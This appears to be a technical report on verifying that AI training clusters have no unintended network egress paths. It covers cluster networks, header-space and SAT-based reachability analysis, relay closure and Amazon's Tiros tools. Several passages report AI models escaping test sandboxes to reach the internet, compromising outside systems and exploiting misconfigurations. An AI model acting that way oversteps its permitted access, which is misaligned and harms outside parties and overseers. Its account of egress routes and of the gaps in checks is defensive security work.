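# Network reachability verification for isolating AI training clusters

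## The networks of an AI cluster and the ways data can leave them

Network reachability verification calculates where traffic on a computer network can go. A program reads the settings or forwarding tables of the network's devices, builds a logical model from them, and works out whether any packet could travel from one given place to another, without sending any traffic. Amazon and Microsoft built such programs for their own clouds, and the open-source tool Batfish does similar work on networks with equipment from many vendors. Their builders mostly wanted to catch mistakes that expose a customer's database or cut off a service.

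Developers of large AI models also worry that a cluster holding a valuable or dangerous model may have an unintended route to the outside. An egress path is any route by which data can leave a protected network, and it is unintended if the operator's policy does not allow it. A verification tool might let an outside auditor confirm that a cluster has no unintended egress path. How much that confirmation would be worth depends on how the cluster's networks, usually several, are set up.

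### Four networks

The fastest network is the GPU fabric, which joins the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the arithmetic of training. Each training step is spread over thousands of these chips, which have to exchange results before any of them can continue. The fabric is usually InfiniBand, which was made for supercomputers, or Ethernet with remote direct memory access, where a network card writes straight into another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes training networks with millions of links. In the company's largest clusters, an 800-gigabit interface can split into eight 100-gigabit links, each on its own parallel network. A switch that could serve 64 full-speed ports can then serve 512 slower ones, so two tiers of switches are enough to connect about 131,000 GPUs.

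The storage network carries training data to the GPUs and checkpoints back from them. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training so that a run can restart after a crash. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, points out that this copy is portable. Anyone who can read the checkpoint store and reach the internet from the same machine has most of the access needed to steal the model.

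Researchers log in and submit jobs over the front-end network. Scheduling software such as Kubernetes uses it to place the jobs on servers, and the jobs use it to fetch software packages and send back logs. If the cluster runs finished models for users (inference), their requests and the models' answers also travel over this network. Most intended egress paths run through it, so most of the filtering happens there.

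Operators use the management network to power, boot, monitor and repair servers and switches. They do much of this through baseboard management controllers, small computers on each server's main board that stay on when the server is off. FAI recommends putting this network in the most sensitive class, because a compromise there can spread across the cluster.

A GPU server commonly connects to all four networks, even though diagrams show them as separate. Data that cannot leave through the fabric may therefore cross the server's memory to the front-end card and leave from there. Ordinary security equipment is of limited help inside the cluster. Most of the bytes in training move between machines within the building, at rates that make inspection impractical, and FAI notes that accelerator fabrics lack points where a firewall could inspect or block traffic.

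### One packet on its way out

Suppose a program on a training server tries to open a web connection to a machine on the internet. The operating system puts the data into packets. Each packet begins with a header that contains the source address, destination address, protocol, and two port numbers, which identify the programs at either end. In this example, the server's address is 10.20.4.17 and the packet is going to 203.0.113.50, port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic.

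The server belongs to a subnet, a block of addresses that share their leading bits. The notation 10.20.4.0/24 means the 256 addresses that share the first 24 bits of 10.20.4.0. The destination is outside the server's subnet, so the server sends the packet to its gateway, the device that forwards traffic beyond the subnet. If the cluster runs in a virtual private cloud (VPC), a customer's own virtual network inside a cloud provider, a security group checks the packet before it reaches the gateway. A security group is a list of permitted connections attached to one machine's network interface. It tracks connections, so the reply to a permitted request needs no rule of its own.

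The subnet's route table then determines the next stop. A short one might look like this:

| Destination | Next stop |
|---|---|
| 10.20.0.0/16 | Stay inside the VPC |
| 0.0.0.0/0 | Address translation gateway |

The most specific matching row applies. The packet's destination does not match the upper row, so the network uses the lower one, which matches every address. Without that row, no row would match and the network would drop the packet. At the edge of the subnet, the packet must also pass an access control list (ACL), whose rules permit or deny packets by address, port and protocol. The device reads the list from the top and applies the first rule that matches. A basic ACL like this one keeps no record of connections, so it also needs a rule that permits replies.

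Addresses that begin with 10 are private. Many organizations reuse them, and the public internet does not carry traffic to them. A network address translation (NAT) gateway therefore replaces the packet's private source address with a public one and records the change so that it can send the reply back to the right server. The NAT gateway's subnet has its own route table, which directs the packet to the internet gateway that connects the VPC to the internet. Underneath this virtual network, physical switches and routers move the packet hop by hop, each using a forwarding table that pairs blocks of destination addresses with outgoing links.

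The packet gets out only if every one of these steps lets it through, so an operator can stop it in several places. Whether an added route opens a path depends on all the other settings, so an engineer often cannot tell from reading a single file.

Data can also leave through a relay, a machine that accepts a request and then opens its own connection to the internet. A server that hands out software packages may do this when it receives a request from the training server at 10.20.4.17. The training server's data may then reach the internet even though none of its packets do.

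### Policy, configuration, tables, hardware

Two people who both call a network isolated may mean different things, for example if one has read the policy document and the other has looked at the cables.

| Layer | What it consists of | How it can depart from the layer above |
|---|---|---|
| Stated policy | A rule in words, such as "training servers reach nothing outside except the package server" | |
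| Configuration | The routes, ACLs, security groups and gateways that the operator writes | An engineer writes a wrong rule or forgets an old one |
| Forwarding tables | The entries that devices derive from the configuration and use for each packet | A software bug, a failed update, or a route learned from a neighbouring device |
| Hardware and cabling | Switch chips, network cards, cables | A chip misapplies its table, or somebody plugs in an unrecorded cable |

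The control plane is the software that turns configuration into forwarding tables. The data plane consists of those tables and the hardware and software that handle each packet. How far the data plane can differ from the control plane varies by network. On most networks, switches exchange routes and recompute their tables whenever a link fails. OpenAI has turned this off in its newest GPU fabrics. Each switch gets a static table when engineers first configure it, and the sender writes the path into the packet's destination address. This makes the tables easier to predict, but it also means that a model of the fabric has to cover every address a network card might write.

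Anthropic's tests of its Claude models in 2026 show how a network's configuration can depart from policy. The company was testing the models' hacking skills on simulated networks, and the prompts told Claude that it had no internet access. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model had reached the open internet from an outside partner's test environment and compromised real systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes the company's explanation that "due to a misconfiguration, it was mistakenly connected to the open internet". The larger search of 481 million transcripts brought the count to four, all in tests built by the same partner. According to Anthropic, the tests ran on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems, so the damage fell on outsiders. The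 earliest incident dated from April and the review began in late July, so the mismatch between policy and configuration went unnoticed for about three months.

### What an operator stands to lose

Security teams discuss a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, more than any other asset. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organization RAND (2024), explains why. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A thief who has the weights needs little more than computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture to use the model without restrictions or monitoring.

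RAND lists 38 ways to attack a developer's model weights. Of these, reachability verification applies most directly to incorrect configuration. It does not protect against bribery and offers little protection against stolen passwords.

The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, so a thief needs a high-bandwidth path or a lot of time to steal them. Other secrets are much smaller. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND framework to the techniques behind AI progress and observes that these can leak through low-bandwidth channels, even a conversation. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on AI security, said in a talk that such a secret can be a couple of lines of code (Thiergart, 2025, *Security*). A path that passes one packet a minute is enough to leak a secret of that size. Verification tools define reachability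 as whether at least one packet can get through, which is the right test for a small secret and a very strict one for weights.

Unwanted traffic may also start with the model itself. In July 2026 OpenAI models got round controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot". A configuration check could in principle have caught the open connection in Anthropic's tests beforehand. Such a check is a weaker defence against an agent that finds new flaws in permitted software, because route tables do not record those flaws.

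### RAND's security levels

How much isolation a cluster needs depends on the attacker. RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a system at each level should be able to stop. It gives a benchmark set of measures for each level, which includes the measures of all lower levels.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it asks of the network |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Commercial network security, such as a firewall that inspects application traffic |
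| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights only on servers; ongoing monitoring of critical security configurations |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Staff work with weights only through a narrow reviewed interface, a machine with capped output, or an isolated network |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Weights in a setup physically separate from the outside world, with hardware limits on what flows out |
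| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for copies in production use |

The exception at SL5 is large. Customers reach commercial models online, so the copies that serve them need some connection, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states. A training cluster serves no customers, so having no paths out is a more realistic goal there than on an inference cluster, where the claim has to be that there are no paths out except specified ones.

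RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each strong enough to hold if all the others fail. A proof about the network would support one of these layers.

In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that some were lower. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the task force's draft standard for the top level, calls for a network with no external connections.

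### What the laboratories say they block

The usual policy is default-deny egress, which blocks all outbound traffic except what an allowlist permits. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes one version. OpenAI's research clusters ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud under Kubernetes and could send traffic only to predefined internet destinations. Private links to cloud services, which avoid the public internet, kept the allowlist short. OpenAI also said that research sometimes makes it vital to allow exceptions, with other controls to compensate. It cited testing by internal and external red teams, who play the attacker, and a penetration test by a security consultancy as evidence that these measures worked. Such tests are good at finding holes, but they cover only the routes the testers thought to try.

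A developer may not know all the ways data can leave its own systems. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that beginning to cap the rate at which data leaves the systems holding its model weights had been a "forcing function" to understand how data flows out of them, so its earlier understanding presumably had gaps. In a longer report on the same measures, Anthropic added that weights may eventually have to move to air-gapped networks, which have no connection to any outside network. In July, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had already air-gapped parts of its infrastructure and hardened its deny-by-default rule.

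The incidents of 2026 led both companies to go further. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had cut off most outbound internet traffic from its systems, which leaves an allowlist of unknown length. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a classifier the company built that blocks a model's action when the model unexpectedly gets internet access. According to the same post, a review of recent tests found various misconfigurations in the company's sandboxes, the closed environments where models run code. Models had used these misconfigurations but had not compromised anything outside the sandboxes.

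The new rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) require that the compromise of one workload or supporting service not by itself open a path to the internet or to other internal networks. This is a much stronger property than default-deny, which a configuration satisfies if blocked packets stay blocked while every machine works as intended. Under the new rules, they must stay blocked even after an attacker has taken over any single machine, including a relay on the allowlist. A verification tool can test something close to this if its user tells it to assume, for each machine in turn, that the machine forwards whatever it receives.

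### The claim in exact form

The claim that a cluster has "no egress path" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which sources, destinations and packets it covers. The sources might be only the GPU servers, or they might include the storage machines, the management controllers and an administrator's laptop. The destinations might be only the public internet, or they might include the operator's office network and the cloud provider's own services, from which data could be sent onward. The five packet header fields described above take up 104 bits in IPv4, the older and still common version of the internet protocol. That allows about 2 × 10³¹ combinations, and a claim about web traffic covers a tiny share of them.

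An analysis runs on a snapshot, the record of a network's configuration or forwarding state at one moment, so a result from the morning may be out of date by the afternoon if the configuration has changed. OpenAI said in 2024 that its systems enforce the expected configuration on every change to the infrastructure, usually several times a day. An analysis of the configuration also cannot detect a cable that the configuration does not include.

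Write S for the set of sources, D for the destinations, P for the packets, T for the times and L for the layer, and let A be the set of exceptions that the policy allows. The claim is then:

for every s in S, d in D, p in P and t in T, if (s, d, p) is not in A, then p cannot travel from s to d at time t, according to layer L.

An auditor who is told that a cluster has no unintended way out can ask which S, D, P, T and L the claim covers and what A contains.

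## How software checks that no packet can get out

Engineers usually check whether a training server can reach the internet by sending a test packet. The result shows only what happens to that packet, on the path the network is using at that moment. Sending all of the roughly 2 × 10³¹ possible headers at a billion a second would take about 640 trillion years.

Test packets also miss paths that are not yet in use. *On Static Reachability Analysis of IP Networks* (Xie, Greenberg and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a company with five routers whose operators plan to add two backup links. A filter keeps one branch office's multicast traffic (packets meant for multiple receivers) from leaving the office, but some of it could get out through the new links. A test would not reveal this unless somebody first shut down a main link, because the backup links carry nothing until then. The paper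 proposed reading the routers' settings instead and calculating what would happen to every packet at once.

### Sets of headers

A packet header is a string of bits, so a rule about packets describes a set of strings. Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown (2012), in *Header Space Analysis*, write these sets with the symbols 0, 1 and x, where x stands for either bit. The address block 10.20.0.0/16 becomes

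00001010 00010100 xxxxxxxx xxxxxxxx

and this one line stands for 65,536 addresses. To find the packets that satisfy two rules, a program compares the two patterns position by position. An x agrees with anything. If one pattern has a 0 where the other has a 1, no packet satisfies both and the intersection is empty.

The program models the network as a graph whose nodes are subnets, routers and gateways. Each edge has a set of packet headers that the network will pass from one node to the next. The program computes an ACL's set from its rules, after subtracting from each rule the packets that earlier rules already match. Xie and colleagues showed how to treat routing as another filter. If a router has no route that would send packets for an address out of a given link, that link in effect blocks those packets. The program can then combine routes and filters by intersecting their sets.

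Some devices, such as NAT gateways, also change headers. Kazemian and colleagues therefore model each device as a function that takes the headers arriving at one port and returns the headers leaving by the others, rewritten where necessary.

With these pieces, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Put the set of all headers at the source and the empty set everywhere else.
2. For each edge, take the set at its start, keep the headers that the edge passes, apply any rewriting, and add the result to the set at its end.
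3. Repeat step 2 until a full round adds nothing.

If X(v) is the set of headers at node v and f is the function for the edge from u to v, each step replaces X(v) with X(v) ∪ f(X(u)). The sets only grow, and the number of possible headers is finite, so the process must reach a fixed point, where another round would change nothing. Any packet that could get out would have moved at least one edge along its path each round and ended up in the exit's set. If that set is empty at the fixed point, no packet can get out of the modelled network.

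### One subnet, four configurations

Suppose the training subnet is 10.20.0.0/20, a block of 4,096 addresses inside the VPC 10.20.0.0/16. Its outbound filter permits only TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, and only to port 443 at addresses inside the VPC. Its route table has one row, which keeps traffic for 10.20.0.0/16 inside the VPC. The table has no default route (0.0.0.0/0), the row that would match all other traffic.

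The calculation starts with all 2¹⁰⁴ headers, including those with forged source addresses. The filter fixes the protocol, the destination port and the first 16 bits of the destination address, which leaves 2⁶⁴ headers. The route table has no route to the outside, so the edge to the exit passes no headers and the exit set is empty.

If an engineer then adds a default route to a NAT gateway, perhaps while copying a template from another subnet, the edge to the exit passes every destination except 10.20.0.0/16, because the more specific row still applies to those addresses. "Everything except 10.20.0.0/16" is a union of sixteen patterns of 0, 1 and x. Each has the opposite bit in one of the first sixteen positions and an x everywhere else. The software compares the filter's pattern with these sixteen, which together cover more than four billion addresses, and finds a conflict at the opposite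 bit each time, so the exit set is still empty.

Then somebody widens the filter to allow TCP packets to port 443 at any address. The exit set now contains such packets to 2³² − 2¹⁶ = 4,294,901,760 outside addresses. Some of these addresses are private or reserved, so the public internet would not carry packets to them, but the VPC's settings still let those packets out.

| Exit set | Filter permits TCP 443 to the VPC only | Filter permits TCP 443 to any address |
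|---|---|---|
| **No default route** | Empty | Empty |
| **Default route to the NAT gateway** | Empty | TCP 443 to 4,294,901,760 addresses |

Either change alone is harmless. Two engineers could make the changes months apart, and the first would test theirs and find nothing wrong. The table also shows a limit of a yes-or-no answer. Three of the four configurations pass, but only the original would still pass after one more mistake. An auditor can tell these three apart by rerunning the check on each, once with the filter removed and once with a default route added.

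The NAT gateway rewrites source addresses, so the exit set does not show where the packets came from. Kazemian and colleagues recover the origin by running the device functions backwards from the exit, which gives the set of headers the original sender could have used.

### When data changes packets

Starting again from the safe configuration, with the narrow filter and no default route, the operator adds a proxy at 10.20.32.10. A proxy is a server that makes web requests for other machines. This one is inside the VPC but outside the training subnet, and its own subnet has a route and a filter that let it reach the internet.

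The exit set for the training subnet is still empty because its packets stop at the proxy. But the proxy relays data, so the weights can leave through it.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) addresses the same problem inside a single computer, where a customer runs someone else's program and wants to be sure it cannot leak the customer's data. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, if a confined program calls an untrusted program, the called program must be confined too. In a network, every machine to which a training server can send data must therefore also be isolated, unless the operator trusts it not to pass the data on.

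A tool can apply the rule by repeating the packet calculation to find C, the set of machines that might hold the protected data. At first C contains only the training servers. Whenever a machine in C can send a packet to a relay, the tool adds that relay to C, until C stops growing. The result is the closure of the training subnet over relays. Data may be able to leave if any machine in C can get a packet to the exit. In the example, C grows to include the proxy, whose exit set is not empty, so the check correctly fails.

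The paths the closure finds depend on which machines count as relays. If the operator lists only the known proxies, the closure will miss a path through a forgotten log server that accepts uploads and has internet access. Lampson's rule treats every machine as a relay until somebody has a reason to trust it. This produces more alarms, each of which a person has to resolve. It also covers more than OpenAI's requirement that the compromise of one workload must not open a way out. Suppose a training server can reach a log server, the log server can reach a build server, and only the build server can reach the internet. The closure finds this path, but a tool that assumes only one compromised relay at a time misses it.

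The closure also has to follow connections in both directions. A monitoring server may open a connection to a training server and collect its logs, so data leaves the training server even though it never opened a connection. A check that looked only at the outbound rules of a connection-tracking filter would miss this.

Caches are a less obvious kind of relay. *Verifying Isolation Properties in the Presence of Middleboxes* (2014) describes a network where one host is allowed to read files from a server and another is not. Both hosts sit behind a cache, which keeps copies of whatever passes through it. Once the first host has fetched a file, the second can get it from the cache without receiving any packets from the server, unless the cache has its own rule against this.

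Panda, Lahav and colleagues (2016), in *Verifying Reachability in Networks with Mutable Datapaths*, built a tool for such cases. Its formulas include the history of packets each device has received, and it checks every order in which packets might arrive and devices might fail. Modeling all this makes the general problem undecidable, meaning that no program can answer every question about every such network. The tool therefore handles only a few kinds of property and uses simplified models of caches and firewalls. It also assumes that a firewall recognizes the traffic it is supposed to block.

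### The early tools

Mai, Khurshid and colleagues (2011), in *Debugging the Data Plane with Anteater*, turned reachability into a logical formula. Their tool, Anteater, collects the forwarding tables from a network's routers and describes an unknown packet that satisfies the conditions on every link of some path. It then runs a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. For the training subnet with a default route and a narrow filter, the formula amounts to:

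protocol = TCP, and destination port = 443, and the destination starts with 10.20, and the destination does not start with 10.20

No packet satisfies all of these conditions. With the wide filter, the third condition disappears and the solver finds a packet that satisfies the rest, such as one addressed to port 443 at 203.0.113.50.

On a university network with 178 routers, Anteater found 23 problems and raised five false alarms. Nine of the problems were forwarding loops, in which packets circle between two routers, and at least one had been there for over a month. The other 14 were out-of-date rules, some left from 2008. Because Anteater reads forwarding tables, it can also detect some faults in the routers' own software that a configuration check cannot. In a sample of 78 bugs in Quagga, an open-source router program, Mai and colleagues judged that 67 could visibly affect how packets travel.

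A SAT solver finds one bad packet at a time, whereas the method of Kazemian and colleagues finds the whole set, which is more useful for judging how serious a hole is. They tried it on Stanford University's backbone, which had more than 757,000 forwarding entries and 1,500 ACL rules. After they compressed the forwarding entries to about 4,200, a reachability test took 13 seconds on a laptop. It could have taken much longer, because each rule can split a set into smaller pieces, and in the worst case the number of pieces multiplies at every device. In real networks most pieces meet only a few rules, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of rules in a router.

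Lopes and colleagues published Network Optimized Datalog in 2015. Datalog is a logic programming language in which the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer derives everything that follows from them. The central rule for reachability is that if header h can reach node u, and the link from u to v passes h, then h can reach v. Applying this rule until no new facts appear gives the same fixed point as before. A similar rule adds the closure over relays. Later tools calculate with packets in other ways: Amazon's Tiros uses several kinds of logic solver, Microsoft's SecGuru uses formulas over bit strings, and Batfish uses compact graphs called binary decision diagrams.

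In *The present and future of network verification*, Mahajan (2021) called the analysis of forwarding tables a "solved problem" for devices that keep no memory of past traffic, but thought the tools were not yet ready for devices that do, such as connection-tracking firewalls.

### When "no path" is a proof

Let R be the set of packets that can actually get out, and M the set that a tool computes. The tool is sound for isolation if M always contains all of R, within the layer that the tool models. An empty M then proves that R is empty. M may also contain packets that could never get out, which cause false alarms. If M instead contains only packets from R but can miss some, every path the tool reports is real, but an empty M doesn't prove that R is empty.

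A tool that misses some paths is good enough for debugging, because an engineer can fix each fault it finds. Anteater was built for debugging, and Mai and colleagues are open about what it can miss. It looks only for paths up to a chosen number of hops. In a network of n devices that never rewrite headers, n − 1 hops are always enough, because a packet that visits the same device twice will loop forever. If devices do rewrite headers, a packet may return to one with a different header and leave in a new direction, so a path can be longer. Mai and colleagues expected n − 1 hops to be enough in practice, and they probably are, but that expectation doesn't prove isolation. Running the calculation to a fixed point removes the limit on hops.

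The data can also be wrong. If a network changes while Anteater is collecting its tables, the tool may combine old and new data into a state the network was never in, and that state may lack a path that really exists. Kazemian and colleagues note that a tool that checks periodic snapshots detects only problems that last longer than the time between snapshots. An attacker who controls the configuration might need a path for only a few minutes, so such a tool could miss it.

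For isolation, Xie and colleagues wrote, "a false-positive is much better than a false-negative", so a tool should report too many paths rather than too few. Reporting too many is also more practical. To predict exactly which route a router will choose, a tool would have to reproduce the router's software, including its bugs, and Xie and colleagues counted over 200 software versions in 31 networks. They computed an upper bound instead. The tool assumes that neighbouring networks might offer a route to any destination and that a packet might take any path these routes allow, so some of the paths it reports will never occur.

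Too many false alarms can still make a tool useless. Gupta, in *Formal Verification of Distributed Network Control Planes*, reports a test of this with ACORN, a tool that lets every router in its model pick any route on offer instead of the best one. The test used ten networks based on internet routing data. In all ten, ACORN proved that the network would not carry traffic between outside parties it was not supposed to connect, so the looser model caused no false alarms for this property, which resembles isolation. It could prove in only six that wanted destinations stayed reachable.

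The same caution works for firewalls that track connections. A tool without a detailed model of the firewall's memory can assume the firewall has already received whatever traffic would make it open. The tool will report some paths that no real sequence of packets could create, but it will not miss a real path.

None of these checks helps if the model of the network is wrong. In *Self-evolving network verifiers*, Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever (2026) point out that models written by hand come without proofs, and that well-known tools have been released with errors. They had an AI coding agent extend one such tool to new routing features, and checked the results against a reference, either emulated routers or Batfish. For one feature, the agent followed the published standard, but the results were wrong because the router software that the reference modelled compared two fields in the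 opposite order. In most runs, a second agent then wrote new tests that exposed further errors in a model that had passed all the existing tests. Such testing makes a model more believable, but Protogeros and colleagues acknowledge that it is weaker than a proof. The risk of an error in the model is greatest where routers exchange routes and choose among them, and much lower for a cloud subnet with a fixed route table of two rows.

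### Writing the invariant

A tool checks whatever property its user writes down. An invariant is a property that must hold in every snapshot. For a cluster, the natural invariant is that nothing leaves except what the policy allows. Let E be everything that can leave from any machine in the closure C, and let A again be the exceptions, here the allowlist. The invariant is then that E minus A is empty.

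Suppose the policy allows the proxy to fetch software packages from sixteen outside addresses, 198.51.100.0/28, over TCP 443. The tool computes every packet that can reach the exit from the proxy or the training servers, removes those that A allows, and reports the rest. A proxy with open internet access fails this check, but it passes if the operator narrows its filter to those sixteen addresses.

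If an engineer types /8 instead of /28 in a file that supplies both the proxy's filter and the allowlist, the proxy can send data to 16,777,216 addresses, nearly all of which belong to strangers. The tool still correctly proves that data can leave only to allowed destinations. Kazemian and colleagues simulated a similar slip in Stanford's router settings, a /14 mistyped as a /16, and their tool found the resulting loop in under ten minutes. It could find the loop because the error was in the configuration and the rule against loops was right. When the error is in the allowlist, the tool has nothing to compare the list with, so a person has to read it. Even a correctly typed address may belong to a service where anyone can open an account and receive uploads.

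A no-egress invariant has to be worded to mean that no packet in a class of traffic gets through. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of network automation, defines isolation as the negation of reachability for a class of traffic. This works if the network treats every packet in the class alike. But if the class is all TCP traffic and the network blocks only some ports, "TCP traffic does not get through" could be true of most packets while others still leave through the unblocked ports.

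Forbidding everything outside A is also safer than listing forbidden destinations, because a list leaves untested whatever its author forgot. Mahajan describes an outage on a network whose checks had all passed. When engineers withdrew a route for maintenance, traffic followed an old static route that no check covered, and a firewall dropped it. Mahajan and a colleague proposed measuring coverage, the share of a network's settings that at least one invariant depends on, and Microsoft deployed a prototype.

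An isolation check can also pass because part of the network is missing from it. If somebody enters the sources as 10.20.0.0/24, the check covers only 256 of the 4,096 training addresses. If half the devices fail to load, the model has fewer paths and is more likely to pass, and an empty model always passes. Operators can guard against this by pairing the invariant with a check that must find a path, such as one from each training server to its storage. They can also deliberately break isolation in a copy of the snapshot. If they add a default route and a permissive filter to the training subnet in that copy, a working check should report 4,294,901,760 reachable addresses before they subtract the allowlist. An auditor can ask to watch this test.

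## Amazon's tools: Tiros, Reachability Analyzer and Network Access Analyzer

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, is well placed to model its customers' networks because it wrote the software that implements their route tables and security groups. Its engineers don't have to guess how another company's router chooses among routes. They still have to model more than 30 kinds of networking component, which customers can combine.

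Backes, Bayless and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, presented the company's network model in *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks* (2019). Tiros, the tool they built on that model, powers Reachability Analyzer, which checks whether one part of a customer's network can reach another. Network Access Analyzer, a separate product, searches for any path that breaks a rule the customer has written. AWS offers both for troubleshooting and compliance. A company that trains a model in an AWS VPC could also try to use them to prove that its training servers have no unintended egress path.

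### From a network to a formula

Tiros translates a specification, a snapshot and a query into a logical formula and passes it to a solver. The specification describes how AWS components behave, such as the order in which a firewall applies its rules, and is the same for every customer. The snapshot lists one customer's instances (rented virtual machines), subnets, route tables and other settings. The query is the customer's question, such as whether anyone on the internet can log in to an instance over SSH, the standard remote login protocol.

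Backes and colleagues maintained three translations because the solvers they wanted to use had different strengths. The Datalog translation has about 50 types (such as instance or subnet), 200 predicates relating things of those types, and more than 240 rules. The snapshot becomes a list of facts, such as "instance 1234 is in the web subnet", and the solver Soufflé derives what follows from them.

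Two of the rules define SSH tunnelling, in which a person logs in to one machine and from there to another. With shorter names, they are:

tunnel(A, B) ← ssh(A, B)

tunnel(A, B) ← tunnel(A, C) and tunnel(C, B)

The upper rule lets A tunnel to B if A can log in to B directly. The lower rule joins two tunnels into a longer one, so applying it repeatedly finds chains of any length. Together they compute a limited closure over relays, in which the relays are machines that accept SSH logins. If "can send a packet to" replaced "can log in to", the same two rules would compute the full closure, so the Datalog version of Tiros could follow data through a proxy if somebody wrote the rule.

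Another translation is for MonoSAT, an SMT solver, which is a program that decides whether a formula about numbers, bits or graphs can be satisfied. Here the network is a graph whose nodes are instances, network interfaces, subnets, route tables and gateways. Alongside it is one unknown packet header. Every edge of the graph is either open or closed, and constraints tie the edges to the packet. For the training server at 10.20.4.17, one constraint would be:

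if the source address is not 10.20.4.17, the edge from the server's interface to its subnet is closed

This constraint rules out packets with forged source addresses, which AWS interfaces reject unless the customer turns that check off. For each query, Tiros adds a start node with edges to all the sources and an end node with edges from all the destinations. MonoSAT then searches for a packet that can travel from start to end. For a query about SSH from the internet, Tiros also fixes the protocol to TCP and the destination port to 22.

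MonoSAT has graph reachability built in, so it does not need Anteater's hop limit while the packet stays the same. When a NAT gateway rewrites the header, Tiros continues in a new copy of the graph with a new unknown packet. *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths* (Bayless, Backes et al., 2021) says that Tiros makes enough copies for each query, but does not explain how Tiros calculates the number. A proof of isolation depends on that number being correct.

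The last translation was for Vampire, a theorem prover for first-order logic, and it did not scale. Such a prover allows for instances beyond those it is given, so Tiros has to rule them out with a clause that lists every instance in the network ("x is instance 1, or instance 2, or instance 3" and so on). Vampire works by combining clauses to derive new ones, and clauses this long slow it down badly.

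### How large a network it can handle

Backes and colleagues compared Soufflé and MonoSAT on 10,000 snapshots from December 2018, chosen at random from those that Amazon Inspector had evaluated. Inspector, a security scanner for AWS customers, uses Tiros to find instance ports that machines outside the VPC can reach.

| Time per snapshot | Soufflé | MonoSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 4.1 s | 0.8 s |
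| Median | 5.1 s | 1.39 s |
| 90th percentile | 5.5 s | 1.79 s |
| Slowest | 45.1 s | 2.6 s |

*Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (2019), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, promised answers "in milliseconds". MonoSAT's fastest answer took 800 milliseconds, which is still quick enough to rerun the check after every change. However, these networks were small, and the largest came to 7,517 Datalog facts.

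Backes and colleagues tested the solvers' limits on five series of artificial networks with 100 to 100,000 instances, asking for every open path from the internet to any instance. Soufflé handled 10,000 instances in most series but 100,000 in none. MonoSAT handled 100,000 in most, but in one series it took almost an hour for 10,000 instances, because it has to run again for each different path and that series had a huge number of them. Soufflé took 81 seconds for the same task, including about 45 seconds to compile the query, which could have been done in advance.

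An isolation check should suffer less from this, because the expected result is that no paths exist. One run of MonoSAT is enough either to confirm that or to find a path and fail the check. Network size alone is also unlikely to be an obstacle. OpenAI's two-tier fabric can connect 131,000 GPUs, which would need about 16,000 servers at eight GPUs each, well below the size of the largest networks in these tests.

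### One source and one destination

AWS released Reachability Analyzer in December 2020. The customer chooses a source, a destination and either TCP or UDP, and can also restrict the addresses and ports. If the destination is reachable, the tool shows a path hop by hop, with the rule that lets traffic through at each step. Otherwise it shows what is blocking the traffic.

Older tools of this kind usually stopped at the first component that rejected the packet. An engineer who fixed that component might then run into another. Bayless and colleagues instead had Tiros return a blocked path, a complete route from source to destination together with the settings that would have to change to open it. They divide the constraints in the formula into three groups:

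- U contains settings the customer can change, such as routes and firewall rules.
- N contains fixed behaviour of the AWS network, such as the rule that traffic for the VPC's own addresses stays inside it.
- H contains the customer's query and the internal workings of the model, which the tool must keep.

When the constraints contradict one another, the tool looks for a minimal correction set, which is a set of constraints whose removal makes the rest satisfiable and none of which can be put back without restoring the contradiction. It first removes as few constraints from N as it can, often none, and then looks for constraints to remove from U. The packet and route that satisfy the remaining constraints are the blocked path, and the removed constraints are the reasons for the block.

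For the training subnet with a narrow filter and no default route, the tool should give two reasons why a server cannot reach the internet through the NAT gateway: the filter and the missing route. If someone had already added the route, the tool would give only the filter. An auditor can use the number of reasons to estimate roughly how many mistakes would expose the cluster to the internet, without rerunning the check on altered copies of the configuration.

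The number of reasons the tool gives for a blocked path is only an upper bound on the number of mistakes needed to connect an instance to the internet. Bayless and colleagues' definition guarantees that none of the reasons is superfluous, although they write that a blocked path has the fewest possible reasons. Their own example shows the difference. An instance has no public address, and its security group blocks internet traffic, so there are two reasons why the direct route to the internet gateway is blocked. Another route, through a NAT gateway, is blocked only because a route table entry is missing. The tool might show the direct route first, and an auditor would then think that two mistakes were necessary when one was enough.

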